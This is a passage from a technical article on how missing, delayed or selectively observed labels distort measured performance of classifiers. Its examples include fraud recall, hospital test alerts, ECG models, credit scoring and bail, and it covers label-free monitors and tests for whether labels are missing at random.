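Missing labels can also hide a decline by leaving too few positives to detect it. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, an alarm detected a sudden 0.20 drop in recall 19% of the time when about 25 positives followed the drop, and 85% of the time when about 250 did. All of those cases had labels, so the low detection rate came from the small number of positives, not from bias.

### Labels that arrive late

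Because of labelling delay, recent payments have had less time to get a label, so the labelling mechanism changes every month even if no one changes a policy. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

The effect of delayed labels on a metric depends on which labels arrive first. Suppose that after a month a bank without analysts has confirmed labels for 60% of the frauds its model caught, 60% of those it missed, and 10% of legitimate payments. The labelled payments that the model flagged would include 480 frauds and 90 legitimate payments, giving a precision of 0.84 instead of 0.47. Recall would still be 0.80, because labels arrive at the same rate for caught and missed frauds.

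Prati and de Faria found the same for recall in 200 simulated streams, where positives took about 60 time steps to confirm and negatives about five. Every label eventually arrived, and measured recall was off by only 0.003 on average, although single runs varied a lot (standard deviation 0.066). In one run of another simulation, they report a measured recall of 0.859 and a true recall of 0.711. They attribute the gap to labelled cases over-representing the class confirmed first. That would distort precision, but recall depends only on positives, so the gap more likely came from chance or from the older positives having been easier to catch.

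Caught frauds usually get a label sooner than missed ones. An analyst may call the cardholder about a flagged payment the same day, while a missed fraud goes unlabelled until somebody reads a statement. The table assumes that every caught fraud has a label within days and that reports of missed frauds come in gradually.

| Age of the month's payments | Missed frauds reported so far | Measured recall if the truth is 0.80 | Measured recall if the truth is 0.70 |
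|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 20% | 0.952 | 0.921 |
| Six weeks | 50% | 0.889 | 0.824 |
| Three months | 90% | 0.816 | 0.722 |

A bank that charts its latest months would see measured recall rise from 0.816 to 0.889 to 0.952 while the model stayed the same. If true recall had dropped to 0.70 in the newest month, the last point would be 0.921, which would still look like an improvement. In the last row of the earlier table, the distortion arose only because customers changed their behaviour, but here it arises simply because time passes.

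Delay can also leave a recent period with no confirmed frauds, which makes recall zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria give the chance of this as (1 − p)^(W − d), where p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, W is the number of most recent payments examined, and d is the fixed label delay, measured in payments. With 1% fraud and a window of 500 payments, the chance is 0.7% without delay and 13% with a delay of 300. Software that replaces the undefined value with 0 or 1 puts a sudden jump on the chart.

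### Comparing months at the same age

The usual remedy is to compare cohorts (groups of cases from the same period) at the same age. The bank compares March's recall as it stood two weeks after the end of March with February's as it stood two weeks after the end of February. In the table above, this means comparing figures within a row. A fall in true recall from 0.80 to 0.70 then always appears as a fall, though at two weeks it is only from 0.952 to 0.921. The bank has to store the date each label arrived, or it cannot reconstruct what it knew about February in mid-March.

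The comparison assumes that labels for caught frauds arrive at the same speed in every cohort, and that labels for missed frauds do too. If payment notifications raise the share of missed frauds reported within two weeks from 20% to 50%, the two-week figure falls from 0.952 to 0.889 even though the model hasn't changed. The bank has to wait a few months to check what share of the reports had arrived by week two, and that check leaves out frauds that nobody ever reports.

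The remedy also assumes that a decline affects the frauds that surface early. Suppose the model starts missing 100 more frauds of a kind that victims notice only after two months. Two weeks after the month ends, the bank has labels for 700 caught frauds and the usual 40 missed ones, so measured recall falls only from 0.952 to 0.946, although true recall has fallen by ten points.

Cases whose outcomes arrive late may well be harder to predict than the rest. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) examined models that predict whether a click on an advertisement leads to a purchase or similar action. Even a model unaffected by delayed labels did somewhat worse on cases with longer delays. A recent cohort can leave out these late cases and so make a model look better than it is.

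Waiting longer for labels reduces both problems but delays the alarm. In a simulated mental-health application, *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm for a drop in precision of more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the model began to decline when labels were immediate, but it did not go off before the simulation ended when labels were delayed by months or years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

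Even when cases are chosen for labelling at random, late labels can distort a chart of accuracy by date. *Rethinking Streaming Machine Learning Evaluation* (2022) describes a small experiment on predicting taxi tips in which only 10% of predictions received labels, each after a random delay. The accuracy curve from these labels looked different from the true one.

### An alert that removes the easiest cases

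A model can change the labelling mechanism on the day it goes live. Corbin and colleagues simulated this with laboratory tests whose results doctors could often have predicted. Using Stanford patient records, they trained three models to predict whether a hematocrit, troponin I or sodium test would be abnormal. They trained each model on 40,000 tests from 2015 to 2018, validated it on 10,000 from 2019, and then simulated its deployment on 10,000 from 2020. All of these tests had results, so Corbin and colleagues knew the true AUROC.

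In the simulated deployment, an alert advised the doctor not to order a test when its result looked predictable. At a threshold of 0.9, a result counted as predictable if the predicted chance of an abnormal result was above 90% or below 10%. Corbin and colleagues withheld 5% of alerts at random and kept the labels for those tests. They removed the labels for all other tests that triggered an alert, as if doctors always followed the advice.

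The alerts removed the tests that were easiest for the model, so the remaining labels came mostly from harder ones. Observed AUROC was up to 20% below its true value. A hospital that compared this figure with the AUROC from before launch might conclude that the model had deteriorated and switch it off, even though it was working as intended.

#### Changing the threshold

Corbin and colleagues lowered the alert threshold from 0.99 to 0.51 and repeated the simulation 1,000 times at each setting. Observed AUROC first fell, because more alerts left fewer easy tests with labels, then rose back towards the true value. Near 0.51, almost every test would trigger an alert, so most of the remaining labels came from tests whose alerts were randomly withheld, which are a fair sample of all tests that would trigger one. Observed AUROC can therefore move in either direction when a hospital adjusts its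 threshold, even if the model stays the same.

Each test with a withheld alert counted 20 times, and each test that would not have triggered an alert counted once. This weighting removed the error at every threshold.

#### The price of withholding fewer alerts

With the threshold fixed at 0.9, observed AUROC moved further from the truth as the share of withheld alerts fell from 99% to 1%. The weighted estimate stayed right on average but became more variable. If 4,000 of 10,000 tests trigger an alert, withholding 5% of those alerts leaves about 200 labels among them, each with a weight of 20, while withholding 1% leaves about 40, each with a weight of 100. Withholding more alerts makes the estimate less variable, but doctors then order more of the tests that the alerts are meant to prevent.

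In practice, doctors would ignore some alerts and order the test anyway, which would produce extra labels. Corbin and colleagues advise against using those labels, because doctors may ignore an alert for reasons that are not in the patient's record. Their method treats such labels as missing and relies on cases where the alert was withheld, with a probability set by the hospital. It still assumes that doctors who see no alert order tests as they did before. If doctors learn from the alerts to skip predictable tests on their own, those tests disappear from the data too, and the weights do not account for them.

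### Do monitors that need no labels avoid the problem?

When labels are late or selective, shifts in a model's inputs and predictions are a weak substitute for them. Operators use these shifts as proxies for performance because labels are often unavailable, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* checked 22 input features at every step, and some crossed the alarm threshold before anything had changed. The alerts also did not track the size of the actual drift.

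More ambitious methods try to estimate performance itself or detect only harmful changes. They do not use this month's labels, so a sudden rise in customer reports this month would not affect them. But *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) explains in its review of earlier work that any claim about performance without labels needs assumptions, such as a known share of positives or calibrated scores.

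#### Estimating performance from scores

Some monitoring methods use the model's own scores instead of labels. This gave the right recall in case B because the model was calibrated. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas for one such method, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). CBPE estimates the number of caught frauds by adding up the fraud probabilities of flagged payments, and the number of missed frauds by adding up those of unflagged payments.

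Scores calibrated on last year's payments may not be calibrated on this month's. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the idea to AI safety classifiers, proves that the average score equals the share of correct verdicts if the scores match the frequencies in current traffic.

Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, try to keep the scores calibrated as inputs change. Their method, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), starts from an earlier period with labels, the reference data, and works in four steps:

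1. Train a classifier to tell reference cases from current ones. Its output shows which reference cases resemble current traffic, and these get more weight.
2. Using those weights, fit a calibrator that turns the model's scores into probabilities on the reference data.
3. Apply the calibrator to the scores of current cases.
4. Use the resulting probabilities to calculate the expected value of the metric.

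For example, if large online purchases become twice as common, PAPE gives last year's large online purchases about twice the weight when it calibrates. When PAPE estimates accuracy, the error of the estimate is at most the average calibration error.

Białek and colleagues, who work at the monitoring company NannyML, tested PAPE on US census data. They trained models on 2015 data, used 2016 data as the reference and estimated performance on 2017 and 2018 data in batches of 2,000 cases. After exclusions, 959 combinations of dataset and model remained. The table gives the average error in standard errors. One standard error is the typical random variation of the metric in a batch of that size.

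| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing has changed since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Reweight the 2016 labels | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Random variation alone would give about 0.8, so PAPE leaves little room for improvement on these data. But its advantage over the two simpler corrections is small, and two years of census data are a milder test than criminals who deliberately change their methods would be.

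PAPE assumes that P(Y | X) is the same in the reference period and now. This is the second form of the MAR condition, applied to last year's labelled payments and this month's unlabelled ones. PAPE also needs reference cases of every kind that occurs now, which is the overlap condition. So a bank that adopts PAPE because it doubts that its labels are MAR still makes a similar assumption about change over time.

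A new scam that looks like ordinary shopping breaks the assumption about P(Y | X). If it adds 100 missed frauds without changing the records or scores, true recall falls to 0.73 while PAPE's estimate stays at 0.80. Solozobov tested a set of label-free indicators on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes. Together, the indicators detected the changes that affected the inputs in every monitoring window, but they missed a change that altered which payments were fraudulent and left the inputs the same.

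The reference labels can also cause problems. In case D, calibrating on the labelled payments gave a recall of 0.467. Prati and de Faria found a related problem in a real stream of card payments, with labelling simulated so that only 10% of flagged payments received labels. Filling in the missing labels with calibrated scores gave a recall only 0.01 too low when labels arrived immediately, but 0.14 too low when they arrived late. The calibrator could be fitted only to labels that had already arrived.

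#### Alarms based on disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It tests whether the deployed model disagrees more than it used to with alternative versions that fit the training data about equally well. It does not estimate a metric. The versions should mostly agree on familiar cases but may give different answers on unfamiliar ones, where the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

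D3M trains the model's last layer to learn a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. It then calibrates on many batches of familiar cases. For each batch, it draws many alternative sets of predictions, finds how often each set differs from the model's own predictions, and records the highest rate. After deployment, D3M does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of those recorded during calibration. If nothing has changed, about 10% of batches will cause a false alarm.

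Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where models were known to do worse on the new data. With batches of 50 cases, it detected the decline 69% of the time on heart-disease records, 74% on everyday photographs and 99% on images of lymph-node tissue. With batches of ten, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs even with batches of 50.

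They also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. The model's performance barely changed after 2018, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients outside that range, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the true rule linking inputs to outcomes does not change. The new scam changes that rule but not the inputs, so the alternative versions would disagree no more than before and the alarm would go off only at its usual false-alarm rate. D3M can also miss a decline when the rule is stable. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the highest possible disagreement on the new data is no greater than on the old, the chance of detecting a real decline is of the same order as the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. They say a more accurate original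 model makes this less likely.

D3M can also raise an alarm when the model is still doing well. Its theory treats a shift as harmful if some plausible alternative disagrees with the model more than before, even when the model is right. Nguyen and colleagues note that most shifts meet this definition for very flexible models. They prove that the definition matches a real decline only when disagreement increases enough relative to the size of the shift and the model's original error.

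Using both kinds of monitor does not always show whether a model has got worse. Suppose the bank's measured recall falls from 0.889 to 0.816, while PAPE still estimates 0.80 and D3M raises no alarm. This would happen if reporting rose from 50% to 90%, but also if the model missed 160 more frauds that look like ordinary purchases and reporting stayed at 50%. In both cases the bank has 800 caught frauds and 180 missed ones that were reported. It would need labels for a random sample of unflagged payments to tell which has happened.

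## How large is the error in real data?

To measure the error from dropping unlabelled cases, researchers need outcomes for cases that would normally have none. A few studies have such outcomes or substitutes for them. One lender granted some loans at random, one hospital dataset records what later happened to patients whom doctors did not test, and one group of experts judged what would have happened to patients if treatment had continued. Some of the errors were large, but they were not all in the same direction.

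### Heart-attack models and untested patients

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer tested models that look for acute coronary syndrome in electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, and it includes heart attacks and unstable angina. In unstable angina, blood flow is poor but tests find no dead heart muscle. Doctors can confirm the syndrome only by catheterisation, an invasive procedure that shows the heart's arteries.

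The data came from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. Doctors catheterised the patient within ten days in 2,437 visits and ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test in another 65,854. Labels therefore exist for less than 4% of these visits.

Schubert and colleagues fine-tuned three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked whether, within 30 days, these patients died or had a major adverse cardiovascular event. The table gives the AUROC for each outcome.

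| Model | Catheterised: stent or bypass | Untested: cardiovascular event | Untested: death |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. All three models did worse than that among untested patients, so the patients they scored as high-risk tended to be at lower risk than the others.

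#### How selective testing can reverse a ranking

Some forms of the disease barely show on an ECG. A doctor who sees a normal ECG will usually send the patient home, unless symptoms or a blood test suggest disease. The few patients with normal ECGs who are catheterised are therefore often ill, and a model trained on catheterised patients can learn that a normal ECG is a sign of disease.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. Doctors catheterise 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs. Among those with normal ECGs, they catheterise 90% of the patients who have the disease but only 5% of the others.

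| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Among those tested | 36 of 84 (43%) | 216 of 900 (24%) |
| Among those not tested | 4 of 916 (0.4%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would give normal ECGs the higher score. Its AUROC would be 0.54 among tested patients and 0.11 among untested ones. These labels are missing not at random (MNAR).

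Schubert and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation. When 70% of positive cases were invisible to the model and doctors tested selectively, the model's AUROC among untested cases was 0.38. Reweighting the training data by the chance of a test given the ECG alone made no difference. Weights that also used the other information doctors had raised AUROC to 0.64, but a hospital would rarely have recorded that information.

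A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained separate models for different forms of the disease on data from 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their arteries imaged. They then applied the models to the first hospital's patients. The outcome for both groups was a cardiovascular event within 30 days.

| Form of disease the model learned | AUROC, catheterised | AUROC, untested |
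|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery, usually visible on an ECG | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina, often invisible on an ECG | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The unstable-angina model ranked untested patients almost backwards. In the lowest-scoring tenth, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth. The blocked-artery model ranked untested patients fairly well.

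#### How much of the gap comes from the missing labels?

The fall from about 0.75 to about 0.43 involves a change of outcome as well as a change of patients. A cardiovascular event is an imperfect stand-in for a missed diagnosis, because many missed cases cause no event within 30 days and patients can have events for other reasons. When Schubert and colleagues used one outcome for both groups, the gaps were below 0.10 and the blocked-artery model did better among the untested. They made that comparison only for the Chongqing models, so it is unknown how much of the larger fall came from changing the outcome. Even the same event can mean different things in the two groups, because catheterised patients often receive treatment that untested patients do not.

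The models were also trained on catheterised patients, so the gap combines the effects of training a model on selected cases and measuring it on them. Both effects matter to a hospital that wants to use such a model on everyone who arrives with chest pain. But the gap may overstate the measurement error for a model trained on more typical patients.

### Loan applicants accepted at random

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 59,593 applications for small loans from an online lender. The lender accepted 39,579 after scoring them and refused 18,047. It granted the other 1,967 without looking at a score, so this group represents all applicants.

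The researchers trained a model on accepted loans and tested it on other accepted loans and on the unscored group. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a lower score is better.

| | Accepted after scoring | Accepted without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 39% | 66% |
| AUROC | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.209 |
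| Repaid, among the 30% with the lowest predicted risk | 84.4% | 79.4% |

The AUROC from accepted loans was too low because the lender had already refused the applicants who were obviously risky, and the rest were harder to tell apart. With 1,967 loans, the standard error of the AUROC is only about 0.01, so chance cannot explain a gap of 0.07. The simulated laboratory alerts also made the AUROC too low when they removed the most predictable tests.

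The other two measures were too optimistic. If the lender accepted the safest 30% of all applicants, it would see about 500 more defaults per 10,000 loans than it would estimate from its accepted loans. The lender could therefore underrate its model's ability to rank applicants and still lose money because it expected too few defaults.

Performance on accepted loans was also a poor guide to which model to choose. Kozodoi and colleagues ranked 28 versions of one training method by AUROC, first on accepted loans and then on the unscored group, and the correlation between the two rankings was almost exactly zero. The versions may have been so similar that much of the order was due to chance. A comparison of seven different methods gives stronger evidence. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter ranked second on accepted loans (AUROC 0.733) and last on the unscored group (0.680).

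#### Which corrections worked

A later study, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), used the same applications to test ways of estimating a model's performance without the unscored group's outcomes. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of each estimate.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUROC | Brier score | Default rate among those the model would accept |
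|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Reweight accepted loans | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust estimate | not available | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Fill in outcomes from predicted risk | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Reweighting hardly helped, probably because the lender had refused nearly all applicants of certain kinds, leaving poor overlap between accepted and refused applicants. The doubly robust estimate was worse still. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt it to credit scoring, and they attribute its poor results partly to those changes and partly to the difficulty of making predictions from 2,409 features.

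The last method reduced the AUROC error by about 90%. It resembles the multiple imputation that Dervovic and Cashmore proposed, in that it uses a predicted probability of default for each refused applicant and depends just as heavily on those probabilities. This lender was a favourable case because software made its decisions from recorded features, so the labels were probably close to missing at random (MAR). In simulations where a hidden feature also influenced approvals, the method became less accurate, but it was still more accurate than dropping refused applicants.

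#### What the default rates imply

The refusals in this dataset cannot alone explain the difference between default rates of 39% and 66%. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for accepted and refused applicants together would be 58%. Either the dataset contains too many accepted loans to represent all applicants, or the unscored group differs in some other way.

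The first explanation is plausible. Accepted loans make up 69% of the scored applications in the data, but Kozodoi and colleagues give the lender's historical acceptance rate as 20–40%. At those rates, an overall default rate of 66% would mean that 73–84% of refused applicants would have defaulted. The loans also date from 2013 to 2019, so if the lender made its unscored loans in only some of those years, part of the gap could reflect changes in who applied.

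### Patients whose outcomes treatment decisions hid

Nobody can run the lender's experiment on patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors and families often have to decide whether to continue life support, and if they stop, the patient dies and nobody learns whether they could have recovered. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients admitted to one medical centre between 2010 and 2022.

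The outcome was known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 (68%) recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had limited treatment, or the patient had another fatal problem such as organ failure. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

Shen and colleagues then compared models that differed in how closely they followed the experts. One learned only from known outcomes, while the others also learned from expert estimates. The researchers tested each model on patients who were not in its training data.

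| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

A hospital that compared the three models only by AUROC on known outcomes could not tell them apart. But for the patients with hidden outcomes, the first model's estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because it gave much higher chances of recovery than the experts did.

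The models do differ in Brier score, but the one with the best score disagrees most with the experts. The third model agreed with the experts largely by predicting a low chance of recovery for almost everyone, including many patients who recovered. Its Brier score of 0.407 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every patient a 50% chance.

If the labels were MAR and the experts were right, one model could have fitted both groups, so the conflict suggests that one of those conditions fails. The labels may not be MAR, because the models used only basic facts such as age, the initial heart rhythm and a score for movement, while doctors who stopped treatment had seen much more. The experts may also have been too pessimistic. If doctors usually withdraw life support from patients with a certain sign, hardly anyone with that sign survives, and experts who learned from those cases will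 expect the same.

The 0.410 is therefore the distance between a model and expert opinion, and the model's actual error could be smaller or larger. The third model was trained to imitate the experts, so its closeness to them doesn't prove it is accurate either. The exact figures also depend on how the researchers converted the experts' seven answer categories into probabilities. They used the top of each range, and 0.75 for "more likely than not".

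### Defendants whom judges detained

Bail is the standard example of selective labels. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could choose whom to release better than judges do. They could not measure the error directly because no court had released a random sample of the defendants whom judges would normally detain.

They dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. In one simulation, they estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. This figure measures the effect of a different release policy, not the difference between a model's accuracy among released defendants and its accuracy among all defendants.

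Randomised trials of risk scores do not supply the missing outcomes either. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), giving judges such scores in a large trial had little effect on whom they detained. The trial varied whether judges received the scores, but judges still decided whom to release, so the outcomes for detained defendants remained missing.

### A study in which missing labels mattered less than a rerun

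Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, offers contrary evidence. A fairness audit checks whether a model works equally well for different groups, such as men and women, and may recommend a method for reducing the differences. Tomar ran audits on US census survey data with five candidate methods, then hid some people's race and sex and checked whether the recommended method changed.

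The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and only reran the audit with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Even when the audit had labels for at most 10% of the largest group and a quarter of that share in other groups, the recommendation changed in 44.6% of comparisons.

Hiding every label raised it to 60.2%. Much of that increase was an artefact of the audit choosing alphabetically between three of the candidate methods, which produce identical models without group labels. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

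Someone who saw only the 37.3% figure might blame the missing labels for instability the audit would have had anyway. An operator who finds a gap between two groups of cases should therefore first check how much the metric varies from one run or sample to the next.

However, the study provides little evidence about missing outcomes, because the hidden values were race and sex and every person's true outcome was known. Tomar hid race and sex only from the methods that adjust the model, and used the complete labels to evaluate the results and choose a recommendation. Tomar therefore never had to measure performance on a selected group, which is the step that went wrong for the lender.

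The comparison with reruns is also limited because each new seed changed both the program's random choices and the people in the sample. The 53.8% reflects both changes, and Tomar notes that a rerun on the same people might have changed fewer recommendations. Counting changed recommendations also doesn't distinguish random variation from bias. An auditor can reduce random variation by averaging many reruns, but if labels are missing selectively, every rerun can be wrong in the same direction.

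### How typical are these cases?

Outcomes go missing wherever institutions screen people in or out, and Liu and colleagues call the problem pervasive beyond criminal justice. Direct measurements of its size are much rarer. Kozodoi and colleagues knew of only one earlier group of credit studies, from 2003 to 2007, with a similar sample of applicants. Such samples are rare because few lenders want to lend to people they expect to default.

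Existing studies probably lean towards large errors. Researchers are more likely to look for hidden outcomes where they already suspect a problem, and a finding that a model does worse than chance is easier to publish than a finding that it works as expected. In these examples, the labels also covered less than half of the cases that mattered: under 4% of the emergency visits, 43% of the cardiac-arrest patients, and the 20–40% of applicants whom the lender normally accepted. A bank that learns the outcome of 99% of its payments has much less room for error, at least when it measures accuracy.

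Each dataset comes from a single institution or a pair of hospitals, and none involves payment fraud, misuse filters or chatbot answers, so operators of those systems cannot use these figures to correct their own results. Even for one lender and one model, using only the accepted loans made the ranking look worse than it was and the expected losses look better.

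## Can the data at hand show why labels are missing?

Reweighting gives the bank the correct recall of 0.80 in case B, where labels are MAR, but 0.467 in case D, where they are MNAR. A bank would therefore want to know which case it is in. Its records can often show that labels are not missing completely at random (MCAR). But when the features are complete and only the label can be missing, no test of the records alone can distinguish MAR from MNAR.

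### Testing for MCAR

If labels are MCAR, labelled and unlabelled payments have the same mix of features, apart from chance differences. The bank can check this because it has the features of every payment. In case D, 65% of labelled payments are flagged and none of the unlabelled ones are, so the labels cannot be MCAR.

Roderick Little published a formal version of this comparison in 1988, and it is still the most widely used test for MCAR, according to *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025). Little's test sorts cases into groups by which of their values are missing, then measures how far each group's averages are from the overall averages. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the formula as

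d² = sum over groups p of N_p × (x̄_p − μ_p)ᵀ Σ_p⁻¹ (x̄_p − μ_p).

Here N_p is the number of cases in group p, x̄_p contains the group's averages for its observed variables, μ_p contains the estimated overall averages of the same variables, and Σ_p is the covariance matrix of those variables. A large d² is evidence against MCAR.

When only the label can be missing, the cases form two groups, labelled and unlabelled. *A Novel Test of Missing Completely at Random* derives a statistic that equals Little's here and uses only the features and the labelling indicator R. With a single feature, it reduces to d² = n × r², where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between the feature and R. If labels are MCAR, d² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The table gives the test results for the four cases, with the model's flag as the only feature.

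| | Flagged payments with a label | Unflagged payments with a label | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (MCAR) | 50% | 50% | Usually below 3.84 |
| Case B (MAR) | 100% | 10% | 6,047 |
| Case C (MNAR) | 76% | 99% | 1,480 |
| Case D (MNAR) | 100% | 11% | 5,799 |

The test correctly rejects MCAR in cases B, C and D. But it gives almost the same result in case B as in case D.

#### Classifier-based tests

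Little's test compares averages, so it can miss other differences. For example, if analysts checked only the smallest and largest payments, the checked and unchecked payments could still have the same average amount. Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025) point out in *MechDetect* that the test also assumes a multivariate normal distribution, which real data often do not follow.

A more flexible approach is to train a classifier to predict from the features whether a case has a label. If labels are missing completely at random (MCAR), the classifier should do no better than chance on new cases, with an AUROC of about 0.5. *From Administrative Chaos to Analytical Cohorts* (2025) applied logistic regression in this way to university records, where the type of school a student had attended was often missing. The student's decade of entry, degree and province of birth predicted whether the school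 type was missing with an AUROC of 0.998, which rules out MCAR.

If the features determined exactly which cases had a label, the labels would be MAR, but the bank could not reweight. Every kind of case would have either all of its labels or none, so there would be no overlap between labelled and unlabelled cases. A very high AUROC is therefore less reassuring than it may look, even though it leaves little for the missing value itself to explain.

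The classifier and Little's test are still useful for finding which features to include in the weights and which kinds of case have hardly any labels. The size of the difference matters more than its statistical significance. With a million payments, a correlation of 0.002 gives a d² of 4, which is enough to reject MCAR but may have no practical effect on recall.

#### What passing the test means

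Labels can pass a test for MCAR and still be MNAR. Suppose the bank has labels for a random half of its flagged payments and exactly half of its unflagged ones, but the labelled unflagged payments include only 20 of the 200 missed frauds. The flag is then unrelated to whether a payment has a label, so d² is zero. But the bank would have labels for 400 caught frauds and 20 missed ones, and would measure a recall of 0.95 instead of 0.80.

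A better test would not solve this. Berrett and Samworth (2022), in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random*, worked out which departures from MCAR a test can detect without assuming a particular distribution for the data. When some cases are complete, such a test can detect only differences between complete and incomplete cases in the variables recorded for both. For the bank, these are differences in features between labelled and unlabelled payments. If there are no such differences, the data are fully consistent with MCAR, whatever the true labelling mechanism.

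### Two explanations for the same counts

Once the bank has rejected MCAR, it still has to choose between MAR and MNAR. The recorded flag predicts which payments have labels, but that does not establish MAR, because whether a payment has a label may also depend on what the label would be. The bank cannot check this by adding the label to its regression, since the regression compares labelled with unlabelled payments and the label is missing for the second group.

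In case D, the counts fit several explanations for the missing labels, one in each row of the table. The flagged payments all have labels, so only the 8,300 unflagged ones matter. Among these, the bank has labels for 100 frauds and 810 legitimate payments, and none for the other 7,390.

| Frauds the model missed | Share of those frauds with a label | Share of unflagged legitimate payments with a label | Recall |
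|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 9.9% | 0.889 |
| 200 (the truth) | 50% | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| 912 (MAR) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.467 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 12.9% | 0.286 |

Every row produces 100 labelled frauds, 810 labelled legitimate payments and 7,390 unlabelled payments. A similar row could be written for any number of missed frauds from 100 to 7,490.

Every row also has the same likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given explanation. Let p be the fraud rate among unflagged payments, a the chance that a fraud gets a label, and b the chance that a legitimate payment gets one. An unflagged payment then has probability p × a of being a labelled fraud and probability (1 − p) × b of being a labelled legitimate payment. Otherwise, it is unlabelled.

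Under the true explanation, these probabilities are 0.024 × 0.50 = 0.012 for a labelled fraud and 0.976 × 0.10 = 0.098 for a labelled legitimate payment. Under MAR they are 0.110 × 0.110 = 0.012 and 0.890 × 0.110 = 0.098. A test comparing the two explanations would find no difference, even with ten times as many payments, because the bank has to estimate three unknowns, p, a and b, from only two independent proportions.

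Adding features does not remove the problem either. If the bank also recorded whether the addresses matched, it would have three unknowns and two proportions for payments with matching addresses, and the same for payments without them. The extra feature may make MAR more believable, but the bank cannot confirm it from the counts.

The counts do rule out some explanations. For example, the bank cannot have labels for only 5% of the unflagged legitimate payments, because 810 labels would then imply 16,200 such payments, and there are only 8,300 unflagged payments. The bank might also reject a figure of 912 missed frauds as implausible given its losses, but that would require information from outside these counts.

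### Every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart

Molenberghs and colleagues showed that the problem is general. For any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, they construct a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. Their construction has four steps:

1. Fit the MNAR model.
2. Rewrite the fitted model as three factors: how common each pattern of missing values is, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones.
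3. Keep the first two factors and replace the third with the distribution that MAR implies.
4. Show that this replacement exists and is unique.

The fit does not change, because the likelihood of the observed data sums the probabilities of all possible missing values, which always add up to 1. The third factor therefore disappears from the likelihood and affects only predictions about the values nobody saw.

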